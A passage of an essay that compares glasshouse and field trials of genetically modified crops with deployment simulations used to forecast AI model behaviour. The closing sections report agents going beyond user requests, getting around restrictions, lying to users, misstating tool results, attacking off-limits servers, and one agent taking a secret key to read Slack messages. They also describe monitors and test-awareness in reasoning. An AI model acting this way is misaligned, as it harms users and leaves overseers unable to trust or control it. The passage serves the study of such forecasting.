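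The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) models caterpillar deaths by combining laboratory and field evidence. Laboratory tests provide a curve, *m*(*D*), for the share of caterpillars that die at pollen dose *D*, and field measurements provide the dose *D*(*x*) at distance *x* from the maize. The expected mortality at that distance is *m*(*D*(*x*)). A later version of the model allows for differences in sensitivity between species and separates deaths close to the field from deaths across a wider area.

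Estimates based on counting pollen grains indicate that only species with very high or extreme sensitivity to the Bt protein in MON810 maize could be at risk, and nobody has yet identified one. EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* calls the risk "largely hypothetical", but still recommends a 20-metre gap between MON810 fields and protected habitats where sensitive species may live, because there are few data on species that aren't pests. Darvas, Gyurcsó and colleagues (2022) warn in *Potential Risk of Pollen from Genetically Modified MON 810 Maize* that estimates based on pollen counts may be wrong, because the amount of toxin in the pollen varies between events and varieties.

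The laboratory result correctly showed that Bt pollen can kill monarchs, but people mistakenly read it as an estimate of how many would die.

### Wheat that did better only under glass

Tests of the plant itself have a worse record. In *Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat* (2010), Zeller, Kalinina and colleagues in Zurich tested wheat with an added gene for resistance to powdery mildew, a fungus that grows on the leaves. The gene, *Pm3b*, itself came from wheat. The team used four lines, each descended from a separate insertion of the gene, and compared each line with a sister line that came from the same procedure but hadn't inherited the gene.

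In the glasshouse, each plant grew alone in a pot of sterilised soil at one of three fertiliser levels. Mildew infected the plants naturally after a month. The modified plants yielded the equivalent of 3.23 tonnes per hectare, twice the 1.60 tonnes of their unmodified sister plants, and extra fertiliser widened the gap.

The team then sowed the same lines outdoors in plots of about a square metre, with 400 seeds in each. The gene still protected the plants from mildew, but line 2 now yielded 56 per cent less than its sister and line 4 yielded 48 per cent less. One of the four lines yielded about the same as its sister. Lines 2 and 4 also caught far more ergot, a fungus that infects the grain. The infection rate rose up to fortyfold, to around 1 per cent of seeds, which is enough to reduce grain quality. Some of the flower spikes on these two lines had an unusual shape, which may have let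 the spores in. The team had seen neither ergot nor misshapen spikes in the glasshouse.

Vandals removed the tops of some plants in 53 of the field trial's 64 plots, and the team corrected the yields for the damage. But the lines performed very similarly the next year in a neighbouring field, so vandalism probably doesn't explain the reversal.

In the glasshouse, the team sprayed half of the plants with fungicide to see how they did without mildew. Among the sprayed plants, the modified lines yielded less than their sister lines. Zeller and colleagues left the sprayed plants out of their later analysis because the high dose of fungicide had visibly stressed them. That was defensible, but the sprayed plants turned out to be a better guide to the field than the unsprayed ones. The resistance may reduce yield by an amount that the plant makes up only when mildew is severe, and mildew was more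 severe in the glasshouse than outdoors. The team also suspects that drought and competition from neighbouring plants contributed to the field results. Lines 2 and 4 seemed to have the most active copies of the gene, which might explain how they performed, but with only four lines this is a guess.

### Poplars and switchgrass

Faster growth is another trait that greenhouse tests often overestimate. Viswanath, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *Greenhouse and field evaluation of transgenic poplars with modified gibberellin metabolism*, altered the production or action of gibberellins, hormones that promote growth. They made eight constructs, each combining a gene with a promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when and where the gene is active. Five of the eight significantly improved growth in the greenhouse. The team planted trees with six of the constructs outdoors, and only one of those six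 significantly improved growth there.

The move outdoors may not explain the whole difference, because the greenhouse trials also disagreed with each other. In six greenhouse experiments, the best events grew more than twice as fast as the ordinary trees, but they didn't do so when the team repeated the experiments. Among 286 separate insertions, some will rank highest partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next trial. The field trial was also much smaller, with 556 trees against 2,066 in the greenhouse and only 24 trees for one construct, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

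In *Transgenic miR156 switchgrass in the field*, Baxter, Mazarei and colleagues (2017) followed four lines of switchgrass, a tall grass that researchers are developing for biofuel. They chose lines that had looked promising in the greenhouse. The inserted gene delays flowering, which gives the plant more time to grow leaves and stems.

| Line | Yield against unmodified plants, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
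|---|---|---|---|
| T35 | +56% | +25% | +26% |
| T37 | +149% | No significant change | −41% |
| T14 | −44% | −37% | −29% |
| T27 | No significant change | −80% | −96% |

Only T35 kept its advantage. T27 was short and bushy, so taller neighbours shaded it more each year, and a leaf-spot fungus attacked it badly. T37 led in the first season but had fallen well behind by the third, so a single year outdoors would have misled the team too. T37 also flowered in the field after failing to flower in the greenhouse, which is a problem for breeders who hope to confine modified plants by preventing flowering.

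Relative to the other lines, the inserted gene was about as active in the field as in the greenhouse. The team therefore attributes the disappointing growth to the plants' surroundings rather than to failure of the gene.

Greenhouse tests can also fail to predict how conventionally bred plants will behave in the field. Hartman, Hooftman and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic regions in crop–wild hybrids of lettuce are affected differently*, grew non-genetically modified crosses between lettuce and its wild relative at two Dutch field sites. The parts of the genome that affected the plants' traits differed considerably from those found in greenhouse data on the same crosses.

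### Results that held outdoors

Some glasshouse results held in the field. Koller, Camenzind and colleagues (2023), in *Pyramiding of transgenic immune receptors from primary and tertiary wheat gene pools*, used the Zurich research station again to test the same wheat variety with a different mildew-resistance gene, *Pm17*, which came from rye. Four events that had resisted mildew in the laboratory also resisted it through three field seasons, while their unmodified sister lines became infected. The modified plants flowered at about the same time as their sisters and had similar leaf chlorophyll. The team didn't measure yield, the trait on which the earlier wheat had failed.

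In the same trial, a new event carrying *Pm3b* developed yellow leaves outdoors, with chlorophyll readings about half the normal level. It had never yellowed in the greenhouse at any age. Wheat with another rye gene, *Pm8*, caught mildew in the field although it had resisted some strains in the laboratory.

Trees can give stable results too. In *Phenotypic Expression and Stability in a Large-Scale Field Study*, Klocko, Lu and colleagues (2018) report a trial of more than 3,300 poplars, designed to find ways of making trees sterile. The changes to the flowers lasted for three to five flowering seasons, and no tree developed an abnormality that seemed unrelated to the added gene. The researchers write, however, that laboratory and greenhouse results for trees rarely match those from the field.

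### What the closed tests left out

Conditions missing from the closed tests explain the failures better than the glasshouse's milder environment does. In those tests, the Zurich wheat had no ergot and no close neighbours, and the switchgrass lines hadn't yet spent several years competing for light. A glasshouse is usually milder than a field, but the wheat faced more mildew indoors than out.

A tester can compensate for a weak cause by strengthening it, but not for a cause that is missing from the test. If caterpillars will meet only a little Bt protein in the field, a laboratory can feed them ten times as much and watch for harm. But feeding a parasitoid pure Bt protein in a dish, at any dose, doesn't show what happens to it when the caterpillars it depends on disappear. Similarly, keeping the wheat longer in an ergot-free glasshouse would not have revealed its weakness to ergot.

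Laboratory tests also produce false alarms when they leave out something that would have protected the animal. The predators in the laboratory couldn't choose healthier prey. The monarch caterpillars ate leaves dusted with pollen, though wild caterpillars might not have been feeding when the pollen fell.

A laboratory test can predict a field result correctly by coincidence, when different causes have the same effect. In the laboratory, parasitoids that grew in Bt-fed caterpillars did badly mainly because their hosts were sick, whereas parasitoids in the field declined because hosts were scarce. If a crop repelled caterpillars without poisoning them, parasitoids would do well in the laboratory, where a technician supplies the caterpillars, but would still decline in the field.

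The weakness of this explanation is that it's easy to apply after a failure. A field differs from a glasshouse in dozens of ways, so someone can usually find one to blame. The best check is to add the suspected factor to the closed test, or remove it, and see whether the result changes.

A few of the experiments did something close to this. With caterpillars added, the parasitoid tests correctly predicted a harm they had missed before. In the wheat glasshouse, a gain in yield became a loss when the mildew was removed, although the fungicide may have contributed. Koller and colleagues infected plants beside the field plots with a mildew strain collected in Switzerland. In the laboratory, the same strain infected leaves of *Pm8* wheat that resisted other strains, so a closed test using the local mildew could have predicted the field failure. In each case, though, somebody first had to know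 or guess which factor to change.

### Why there is no single failure rate

How often a result from a closed test fails outdoors depends on which trait you measure. The two Zurich teams compared eight wheat lines carrying *Pm3b* or *Pm17* with their sister lines, and all eight kept their resistance to mildew outdoors. But at least two of the four *Pm3b* lines failed badly on yield, as did three of the four switchgrass lines.

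The insect figures include too few real harms to calculate with any confidence what share of them laboratory tests catch, which is the share needed to judge the tests. In the maize review, 36 of 39 groups showed no significant effect, so someone who did no tests and declared Bt maize harmless to everything would have been right for 92 per cent of the groups.

There are also few direct comparisons. Duan and colleagues found only seven species, four predators and three plant-eaters, with at least five observations in both the laboratory and the field. The results broadly agreed for these species, except that the green lacewing *Chrysoperla carnea* was harmed in the laboratory but not in the field. The rest of their comparison compares one collection of species with another. They had too few data to include pollinators. Among the groups that declined in Bt maize, Meissle and colleagues found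 controlled toxicity tests only for rove beetles. Even when the right species is tested, survival in a dish is different from abundance in a field, because an insect can survive and fly somewhere with more food.

Published studies may not be typical either. Ecologists don't register their experiments in advance, as medical researchers commonly do, so nobody knows how many go unpublished. Meissle and colleagues looked for signs that authors had held back results showing no effect and found none. They also didn't find that studies with industry authors or funding made Bt maize look safer. If anything, those studies reported more harm, although two articles supplied over half of the data behind that result. These checks are reassuring about field studies of Bt maize, but they don't cover plants that companies abandoned after a bad glasshouse result.

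The largest gap in the evidence is probably the plants that were abandoned before any field trial. Zeller and colleagues searched for replicated, randomised comparisons of how modified and unmodified plants behave in the glasshouse and in the field, and found none in print. Breeders may well know of many plants whose glasshouse results were reversed in the field, but they discard huge numbers of seedlings before field trials and rarely publish the failures. Field trials are also expensive and need permits, so researchers rarely plant anything that looked unpromising under glass. The Zurich team, however, planted all four of its wheat lines. A breeder selecting on the glasshouse results would have kept line 4, which had the highest yield there, and discarded line 1. Outdoors, line 4 lost nearly half its yield and line 1 did best.

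## What small field trials missed at full scale

Field trials also have gaps, because most cover a small area for a few seasons and the researchers usually decide how to spray and harvest the crop. After approval, farmers may grow the crop across whole regions for decades and manage it as they please.

### A golf-course grass in Oregon

In the 1990s the lawn-care company Scotts and Monsanto engineered creeping bentgrass, a fine grass popular on golf courses, to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so that greenkeepers could spray a putting green and kill everything else growing on it. Bentgrass is hard to confine because it lives for years, spreads by creeping stems as well as by seeds about two millimetres long, sheds its pollen into the wind and crosses with several wild grasses.

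Small trials had already given some idea of how far the pollen travels. Kausch, Hague and colleagues (2010), in *Gene Flow in Genetically Engineered Perennial Grasses*, describe one in Oregon's Willamette Valley with 286 bentgrass plants that resisted a different weedkiller, glufosinate. Their pollen travelled at least 300 metres, despite a border of rye that had worked for other grasses. In another trial, researchers planted five modified plants in the middle of each of two plots, surrounded by ordinary creeping bentgrass and four related species. Pollen from the modified plants produced 0.63 per cent of the seedlings from the ordinary bentgrass, far fewer from two of the relatives, and none from redtop, a relative that grows wild in Oregon.

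Results like these could be a sign of trouble at a larger scale. *Using empirical data to model transgene dispersal* fitted a model to published data from small bentgrass plots and found that pollen might stay close to its source at some sites and spread widely at others, depending on conditions such as wind exposure.

In 2002, while the glyphosate-resistant bentgrass was still regulated as an experimental plant, farmers sowed 162 hectares of it near Madras, in central Oregon, to produce seed. The state drew a control area of about 4,500 hectares around the eight fields, more than 150 kilometres from the Willamette Valley, where most American grass seed comes from. Nobody was allowed to grow ordinary bentgrass inside the area, and the fields had to be more than 400 metres from any bentgrass field outside it. Growers used separate harvesters, moved the seed in sealed containers and burned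 the straw.

The fields flowered in 2003. Researchers led by the US Environmental Protection Agency had placed ordinary bentgrass plants outside the control area as sentinels to catch escaping pollen, and they also collected seed from wild plants. Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, report that 75 of 138 sentinels and 29 of 69 wild plants produced modified seedlings. Most of the crossing happened within 2 kilometres, in the direction of the prevailing wind, but the farthest affected wild plant was 14 kilometres away and the farthest affected sentinel was 21 kilometres away, seventy times the distance in the Willamette Valley trial.

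The count of affected plants includes any plant that produced even one modified seedling, so it makes the spread look worse than it was. About 2 per cent of the sentinels' seedlings carried the gene, and only 0.03 per cent of those from wild creeping bentgrass. But a third of the wild redtop plants tested also produced modified seedlings, and the small trial had not detected any crossing with redtop.

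Small trials are bad at finding rare events. Suppose each modified plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fertilising another plant more than 10 kilometres away. A trial with 286 plants would miss this more than 99 times out of 100, even with perfect monitoring, whereas ten million plants would produce about a hundred cases. A trial can therefore measure everything correctly and still give a misleading picture of a large planting.

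### The seed that got away

Seed escape turned out to be a bigger problem than pollen. In August 2003, strong winds blew cut seed heads out of the fields. The earlier glufosinate trials hadn't looked at escape by seed, according to Kausch and colleagues. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* records an allegation that Scotts twice failed to report the escape. The company settled the allegation in 2004.

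Scotts destroyed the fields after the 2003 harvest and began removing the plants that had escaped. Three years later, 62 per cent of the creeping bentgrass plants that researchers tested in and around the control area carried the gene. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, show that pollen can't account for this. Among seedlings from unmodified creeping bentgrass, 2.7 per cent carried the gene in 2003 and none did in 2006, while at least 90 per cent of the seedlings from escaped modified plants carried it.

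Growers and irrigation staff also unintentionally helped the modified grass by spraying glyphosate along the waterways, which killed ordinary bentgrass and spared the modified plants. Where nobody sprays, the gene neither helps nor harms the grass. The researchers had mainly surveyed canals, ditches and roadsides, so the 62 per cent may not hold for bentgrass elsewhere. They went back at least once a year from 2008 to 2016 and found modified plants every time.

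A second population came from seed fields in Idaho. In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, on the Oregon side of the Snake River, found the grass growing in thick mats in their irrigation ditches, where it trapped sediment and slowed the water. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* explains that the grass was hard to remove because Roundup, a glyphosate product, was the only weedkiller workers could legally use near water in summer, when the ditches were full and the grass was flowering. Regulators didn't approve an alternative until 2017. Scotts spent millions over more than a decade without eradicating the plant, according to Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*.

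In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, the largest the law allowed. The settlement also covered alleged breaches in smaller bentgrass trials in 19 states. In 2015 the USDA agreed to release Scotts from responsibility for controlling the grass after three more years of work, in return for a promise not to sell it. APHIS stopped regulating the grass altogether in January 2017. According to its *Record of Decision*, the agency could regulate only plants likely to pose a risk as a "plant pest", which broadly means something that injures other plants or makes them diseased. That definition doesn't cover a weed that blocks ditches. High Country News put the cost of control at about $250,000 a year, and local people feared they would end up paying it.

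The damage so far has been modest. The grass is a nuisance to farmers, and Kausch and colleagues expected it to raise the cost of weed control but have little effect on wild species. The more serious problem is that nobody can undo the release. Carol Mallory-Smith, the Oregon State University weed scientist who co-wrote the 2017 study, says she warned APHIS that allowing the seed fields amounted to deregulating the grass. If she was right, the grass was effectively released in 2002, when it was officially still on trial, and the 2017 decision changed only its legal status.

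### How long a trial has to last

Bentgrass escaped in the first year it flowered, but some introduced species grow for decades before they spread. Researchers can't observe such a delayed spread in a trial of two or three years, so they have to predict it from how fast the plants multiply during the trial.

In *Can We Use Experiments and Models in Predicting the Invasiveness of Genetically Engineered Organisms?*, Kareiva, Parker and Pascual (1996) examined data from a three-year British trial of modified and ordinary oilseed rape. They found that someone who had data from only some of the sites or years could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about invasiveness. They had so little confidence in short experiments that they recommended extensive monitoring of any released organism whose new trait might matter ecologically.

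The difficulty comes from how populations grow. Ecologists describe growth with a multiplier, λ, the number of plants next year for each plant this year:

*N*(next year) = λ × *N*(this year)

A population spreads if its yearly values of λ multiply to more than 1. Suppose that λ is 3 in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one. Over the two years the population shrinks by 40 per cent, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ordinary average of λ is 1.6, which would wrongly suggest an invasion. A one-year trial would suggest either rapid growth or a collapse, depending on the weather.

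The best evidence on the other side comes from a ten-year trial. Crawley and colleagues (2001), in *Transgenic crops in natural habitats*, planted modified and ordinary oilseed rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in 12 British habitats. The modified plants were never more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones. All the rape, maize and beet died out within four years, and after ten years only unmodified potatoes survived, at a single site.

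This is strong evidence that ordinary arable crops don't last long in the wild, with or without these genes, but it doesn't extend to every modified plant. Crawley's team pointed out that resistance to weedkillers or insects wasn't expected to help plants in natural habitats, and that a different trait might. Farmers have also bred crops like maize for so long that the plants depend on people to sow them and control weeds. Bentgrass, by contrast, already grew wild around Madras before anyone modified it, and regular glyphosate spraying in the ditches helped the modified grass.

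The ten-year result is consistent with Kareiva and colleagues' argument that short trials are unreliable, because Crawley's team answered the question for four crops by running a trial that few developers would wait for. Two decades after the 1996 warning, Alexander (2016), in *Design and analysis of population demographic experiments*, still found that researchers lacked robust methods for comparing the fitness of modified and conventional crops.

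### Same field, different weedkiller

Even a trial that is large and long enough can mislead if people manage the crop differently after release. Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, which began in 2000, tested the effects of changed management for herbicide-tolerant crops. Conservationists worried less about the inserted genes than about how farmers would manage the crops. A farmer whose beet survives a broad-spectrum weedkiller can spray later and kill almost every weed, leaving less food for the many farmland insects and birds that live on weeds and their seeds.

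The researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the modified crop. The farmer managed the conventional half as usual and treated the other half with the weedkiller that the modified crop tolerates. Both halves therefore had much the same soil, weather and history. For each kind of plant or animal, the team compared the two halves on a logarithmic scale:

*d* = average of [log₁₀(count in modified half) − log₁₀(count in conventional half)]

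The ratio *R* = 10^*d* gives the typical effect. An *R* of 0.5 means that the half of the field with the modified crop had half as many weeds, or bees, as the other half.

The team calculated in advance that about 60 fields per crop would give it roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in the more common species. The precision of an average across fields improves only with the square root of their number, so detecting a difference half as large on the logarithmic scale would have taken about four times as many fields. Treating 1.5-fold as small enough was a judgment, and the evaluation could easily have missed smaller effects.

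In beet and spring-sown oilseed rape, the modified halves had far fewer weeds. The weight of weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional halves. The modified halves also had fewer butterflies in both crops, and fewer bees in beet. In maize, by contrast, the modified halves had 82 per cent more weed by weight late in the season, and those weeds shed 87 per cent more seed. In winter oilseed rape, which the team reported on later, total weed numbers were similar, but the modified halves had more grasses and fewer broad-leaved weeds, which tend to be more useful to insects and birds.

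The weedkillers explain this pattern much better than the genes do. Modified maize compared well largely because most of the conventional maize had received atrazine, a very effective weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. A later analysis suggested that the advantage of modified maize would shrink without atrazine but probably not disappear. If the researchers had sprayed modified and conventional beet in the same way, they would probably have found little difference and concluded that modified beet was harmless to wildlife.

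Farmers in the evaluations were new to the crops and might have sprayed differently with more practice. A drop in weed seeds in half a field also isn't enough to predict how many birds a country will lose. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Organisms, Wildlife, and Habitat* describes a survey of some of the fields that found more seed-eating birds where there were more weed seeds. Yet models built on the evaluation data predicted a change in conservation status for only 1 of 39 bird species.

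### When a whole region adopts a crop

The only farming practice the Farm Scale Evaluations let change was weedkiller use, and most trials hold even that constant. Noack, Engist and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, argue that field trials can't show the indirect effects of adoption because they often hold management constant. That is good practice for finding out what a gene does, but farmers who switch to a modified crop may also plough less, spray different chemicals or clear more land.

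A trial plot could not have shown some of the effects in the review. In Brazil, one study found that the spread of herbicide-tolerant soybeans put more glyphosate into rivers and increased infant deaths. Another found more deforestation in the areas where modified crops raised productivity most. In India, farmers who grew Bt cotton sprayed less insecticide, which prevented millions of poisonings a year, although such gains can fade as pests become resistant. In the United States, modified crops increased bird diversity overall, with more insect-eating birds but fewer plant-eating ones.

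These findings come from comparing regions or farmers that adopted the crops to different degrees, so hidden differences between the groups are more likely to bias them than the results of a split-field trial. One compromise is to assign the crop to farmers at random and let them manage it themselves. In a trial in Bangladesh, randomly chosen farmers received incentives to grow Bt aubergine. Their yields were 50 per cent higher than those in the control villages, and their pesticide costs were 40 per cent lower.

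Even that trial was too small to affect prices, as widespread adoption does. By one estimate in the review, modified crops have cut crop prices by 10 to 20 per cent. Lower prices may lead farmers who don't grow modified crops to use less fertiliser or land, which reduces their harvests. A study that compares adopters with those farmers will then overstate how much the modified crops raised yields. At full scale there may be no unaffected group left to compare with. The same problem could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact with one another and with people who never chose to use them.

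### Release as an experiment on society

If some effects appear only at full scale, full-scale release is partly a test. Krohn and Weyer (1994) argued this about modern technology in general in *Society as a Laboratory*. They wrote that when people can learn how a technology behaves only by using it, research and its risks move from the laboratory into society, often without anyone calling it research. Levidow and Carr (2007) applied the idea to European agriculture in *GM Crops on Trial*. Public controversy there pushed regulators towards treating commercial growing as a real-world experiment that also tested official assumptions about how farmers would behave.

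This describes bentgrass well, but one can object that, as a guide to what anyone should do, it permits too little or too much. Medical researchers need the informed consent of each person they experiment on. If the same rule applied to crops, one unwilling neighbour downwind could block any planting, and very few crops would leave the glasshouse. Without that rule, calling a release an experiment places no obligation on the developer, and almost any release could be defended on the grounds that people will learn from it.

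The objection is fair if the claim is only that every release is an experiment. It is weaker if calling a release an experiment also implies some of the usual obligations, such as arranging a comparison beforehand, recording the results and being able to stop. The Farm Scale Evaluations met these obligations fairly well. The Oregon planting had sentinel plants, which is how the 21-kilometre spread was detected, but nobody could stop the release once the seed had blown away.

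Those obligations don't settle who should have a say. Les Ito, who grows onions and beans near Ontario, in Malheur County, told High Country News that local people had had little chance to give their views before the USDA made its deal with Scotts. By then the grass had been in their ditches for at least five years.

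## How well sandbox tests predict agents in deployment

An AI developer can check a forecast about a model within weeks of release, whereas a crop scientist would have to wait several growing seasons. The most direct check comes from OpenAI and mostly concerns ordinary chat. The evidence on agents is more scattered, coming from simulated coding work, copied and live websites, a small shop and a simulated message board.

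### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that replays real past conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The method has five steps:

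1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message, without identifying details, and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Another model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, 20 of them in this study. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
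5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the team corrected two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was.

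Some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

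Across 60 forecasts, for 20 behaviours in each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will get one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for assuming that the model would behave like its predecessor.

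OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The method did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of adversarial prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For banned content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts had never elicited from the models, so they predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the gap narrows, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

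The team had also predicted that the simulation would beat the plain assumption that nothing changes between models. Overall, it didn't. For each behaviour they scored a forecast rate *p* against the *K* bad replies that they found among *N* real ones:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower loss means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common behaviours count for more in this score, and the last two rows of the table did most to raise the simulation's average.

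Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted eight more accurately than the no-change assumption did. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change this much, so a developer can't choose to trust the simulation only where it works best.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about ten times in a hundred million real conversations. The small bentgrass trials had the same difficulty detecting pollen that travelled unusually far.

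### Errors that came from the test itself

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does a calculation with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a large fall from the previous model's 11.0. The rate instead tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues took the openings of real GPT-5.4 conversations and had GPT-5.4 respond to them again in the test setup. Because the model and the openings were the same as in real use, any difference beyond chance had to come from the setup. A crop scientist could do something similar by growing a well-known variety in a new glasshouse and comparing the results with its field record.

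Most of the largest errors appeared in this comparison. The team calculates that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause of the errors was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

This diagnosis is more hopeful than the one for the Zurich wheat, where nobody knew in advance that ergot would matter. A developer can copy its own software more exactly than researchers can reproduce a field in a glasshouse, and it can replay an old model before each release to see how far off the simulation is.

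The other source of error is a change in what users ask. The team measured it by having GPT-5.4 answer openings from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and then from its own. The two sets of replies differed much less than the simulation differed from real use. But the two models came out only about three months apart, and people probably used them for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even for a single model, the rates typically changed more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions may explain some of that drift.

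Older conversations give some idea of how well predictions hold up when use has changed more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Using public data could help outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private data. In the main study's comparison, predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with the public ones, which were still accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones.

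The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because by another measure the forecasts for all kinds of misalignment were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average. Still, the public chats are mostly short and contain little of the tool use in which these behaviours arise.

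### Coding agents with simulated tools

Agent runs are harder to replay than chats, which mostly require text. An agent's next step may depend on a file that somebody has since deleted or a server that was down at the time, and a single run can involve hundreds of such steps. Researchers can't easily recreate these conditions, and connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems instead could cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

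Williams and colleagues tried a way around this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The original runs used GPT-5.4, and the team replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. When the agent called a tool, another model made up a plausible response. That model had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. It could also run commands on a copy of the code.

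They then showed a judge, also an AI model, one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to what guessing would give. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

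A simulation can be realistic without accurately predicting how an agent will behave in deployment. The best evidence of accuracy is that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own coding runs, misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. The study also forecast more misbehaviour in most categories for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't report how GPT-5.5 then behaved. The accuracy of the chat forecasts can't substitute for that result, because the chat study excluded Codex and its largest errors came from a test environment that didn't faithfully reproduce real use. Reproducing the environment is the hardest part of simulating an agent.

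OpenAI now uses these simulations in its release decisions. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of these observations came from deployment simulation. The observed behavior included getting around restrictions and sometimes lying to users.

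OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 runs by Astra and 73 by Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

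The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance, but both figures come from simulations. The card came out on the day of the release, so it could not compare them with public use. The simulation was also less convincing than the earlier one. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, and references to being tested appeared far more often in Astra's reasoning than in the reasoning from the original runs.

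The size of Astra's improvement depends on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits server during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row is the best forecast for an OpenAI employee who wants help with code, because it comes from that kind of work. It provides little information about the situation in the first row, which OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An ordinary sample of coding tasks may contain few or no hacking problems that an agent can't solve. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, and shouldn't treat the failure rate in a deliberately difficult test as a forecast for everyday use.

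### Websites, copied and live

Tests of agents that use websites are a closer parallel to glasshouse and field trials. A researcher can test an agent on a copy of a shop or booking site, or on the real one. A copy is safe and always behaves the same way, but it goes out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark based on saved web pages, and found that 47 per cent were no longer possible or had outdated solutions.

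The replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The best of the six agents tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61 per cent. Developers had been reporting success rates near 90 per cent on another benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks run on live sites, so the drop does not show the difference between a sandbox and the real web. WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and its automatic grading often disagreed with human judges. A program that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51 per cent of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, against 22 per cent on Online-Mind2Web.

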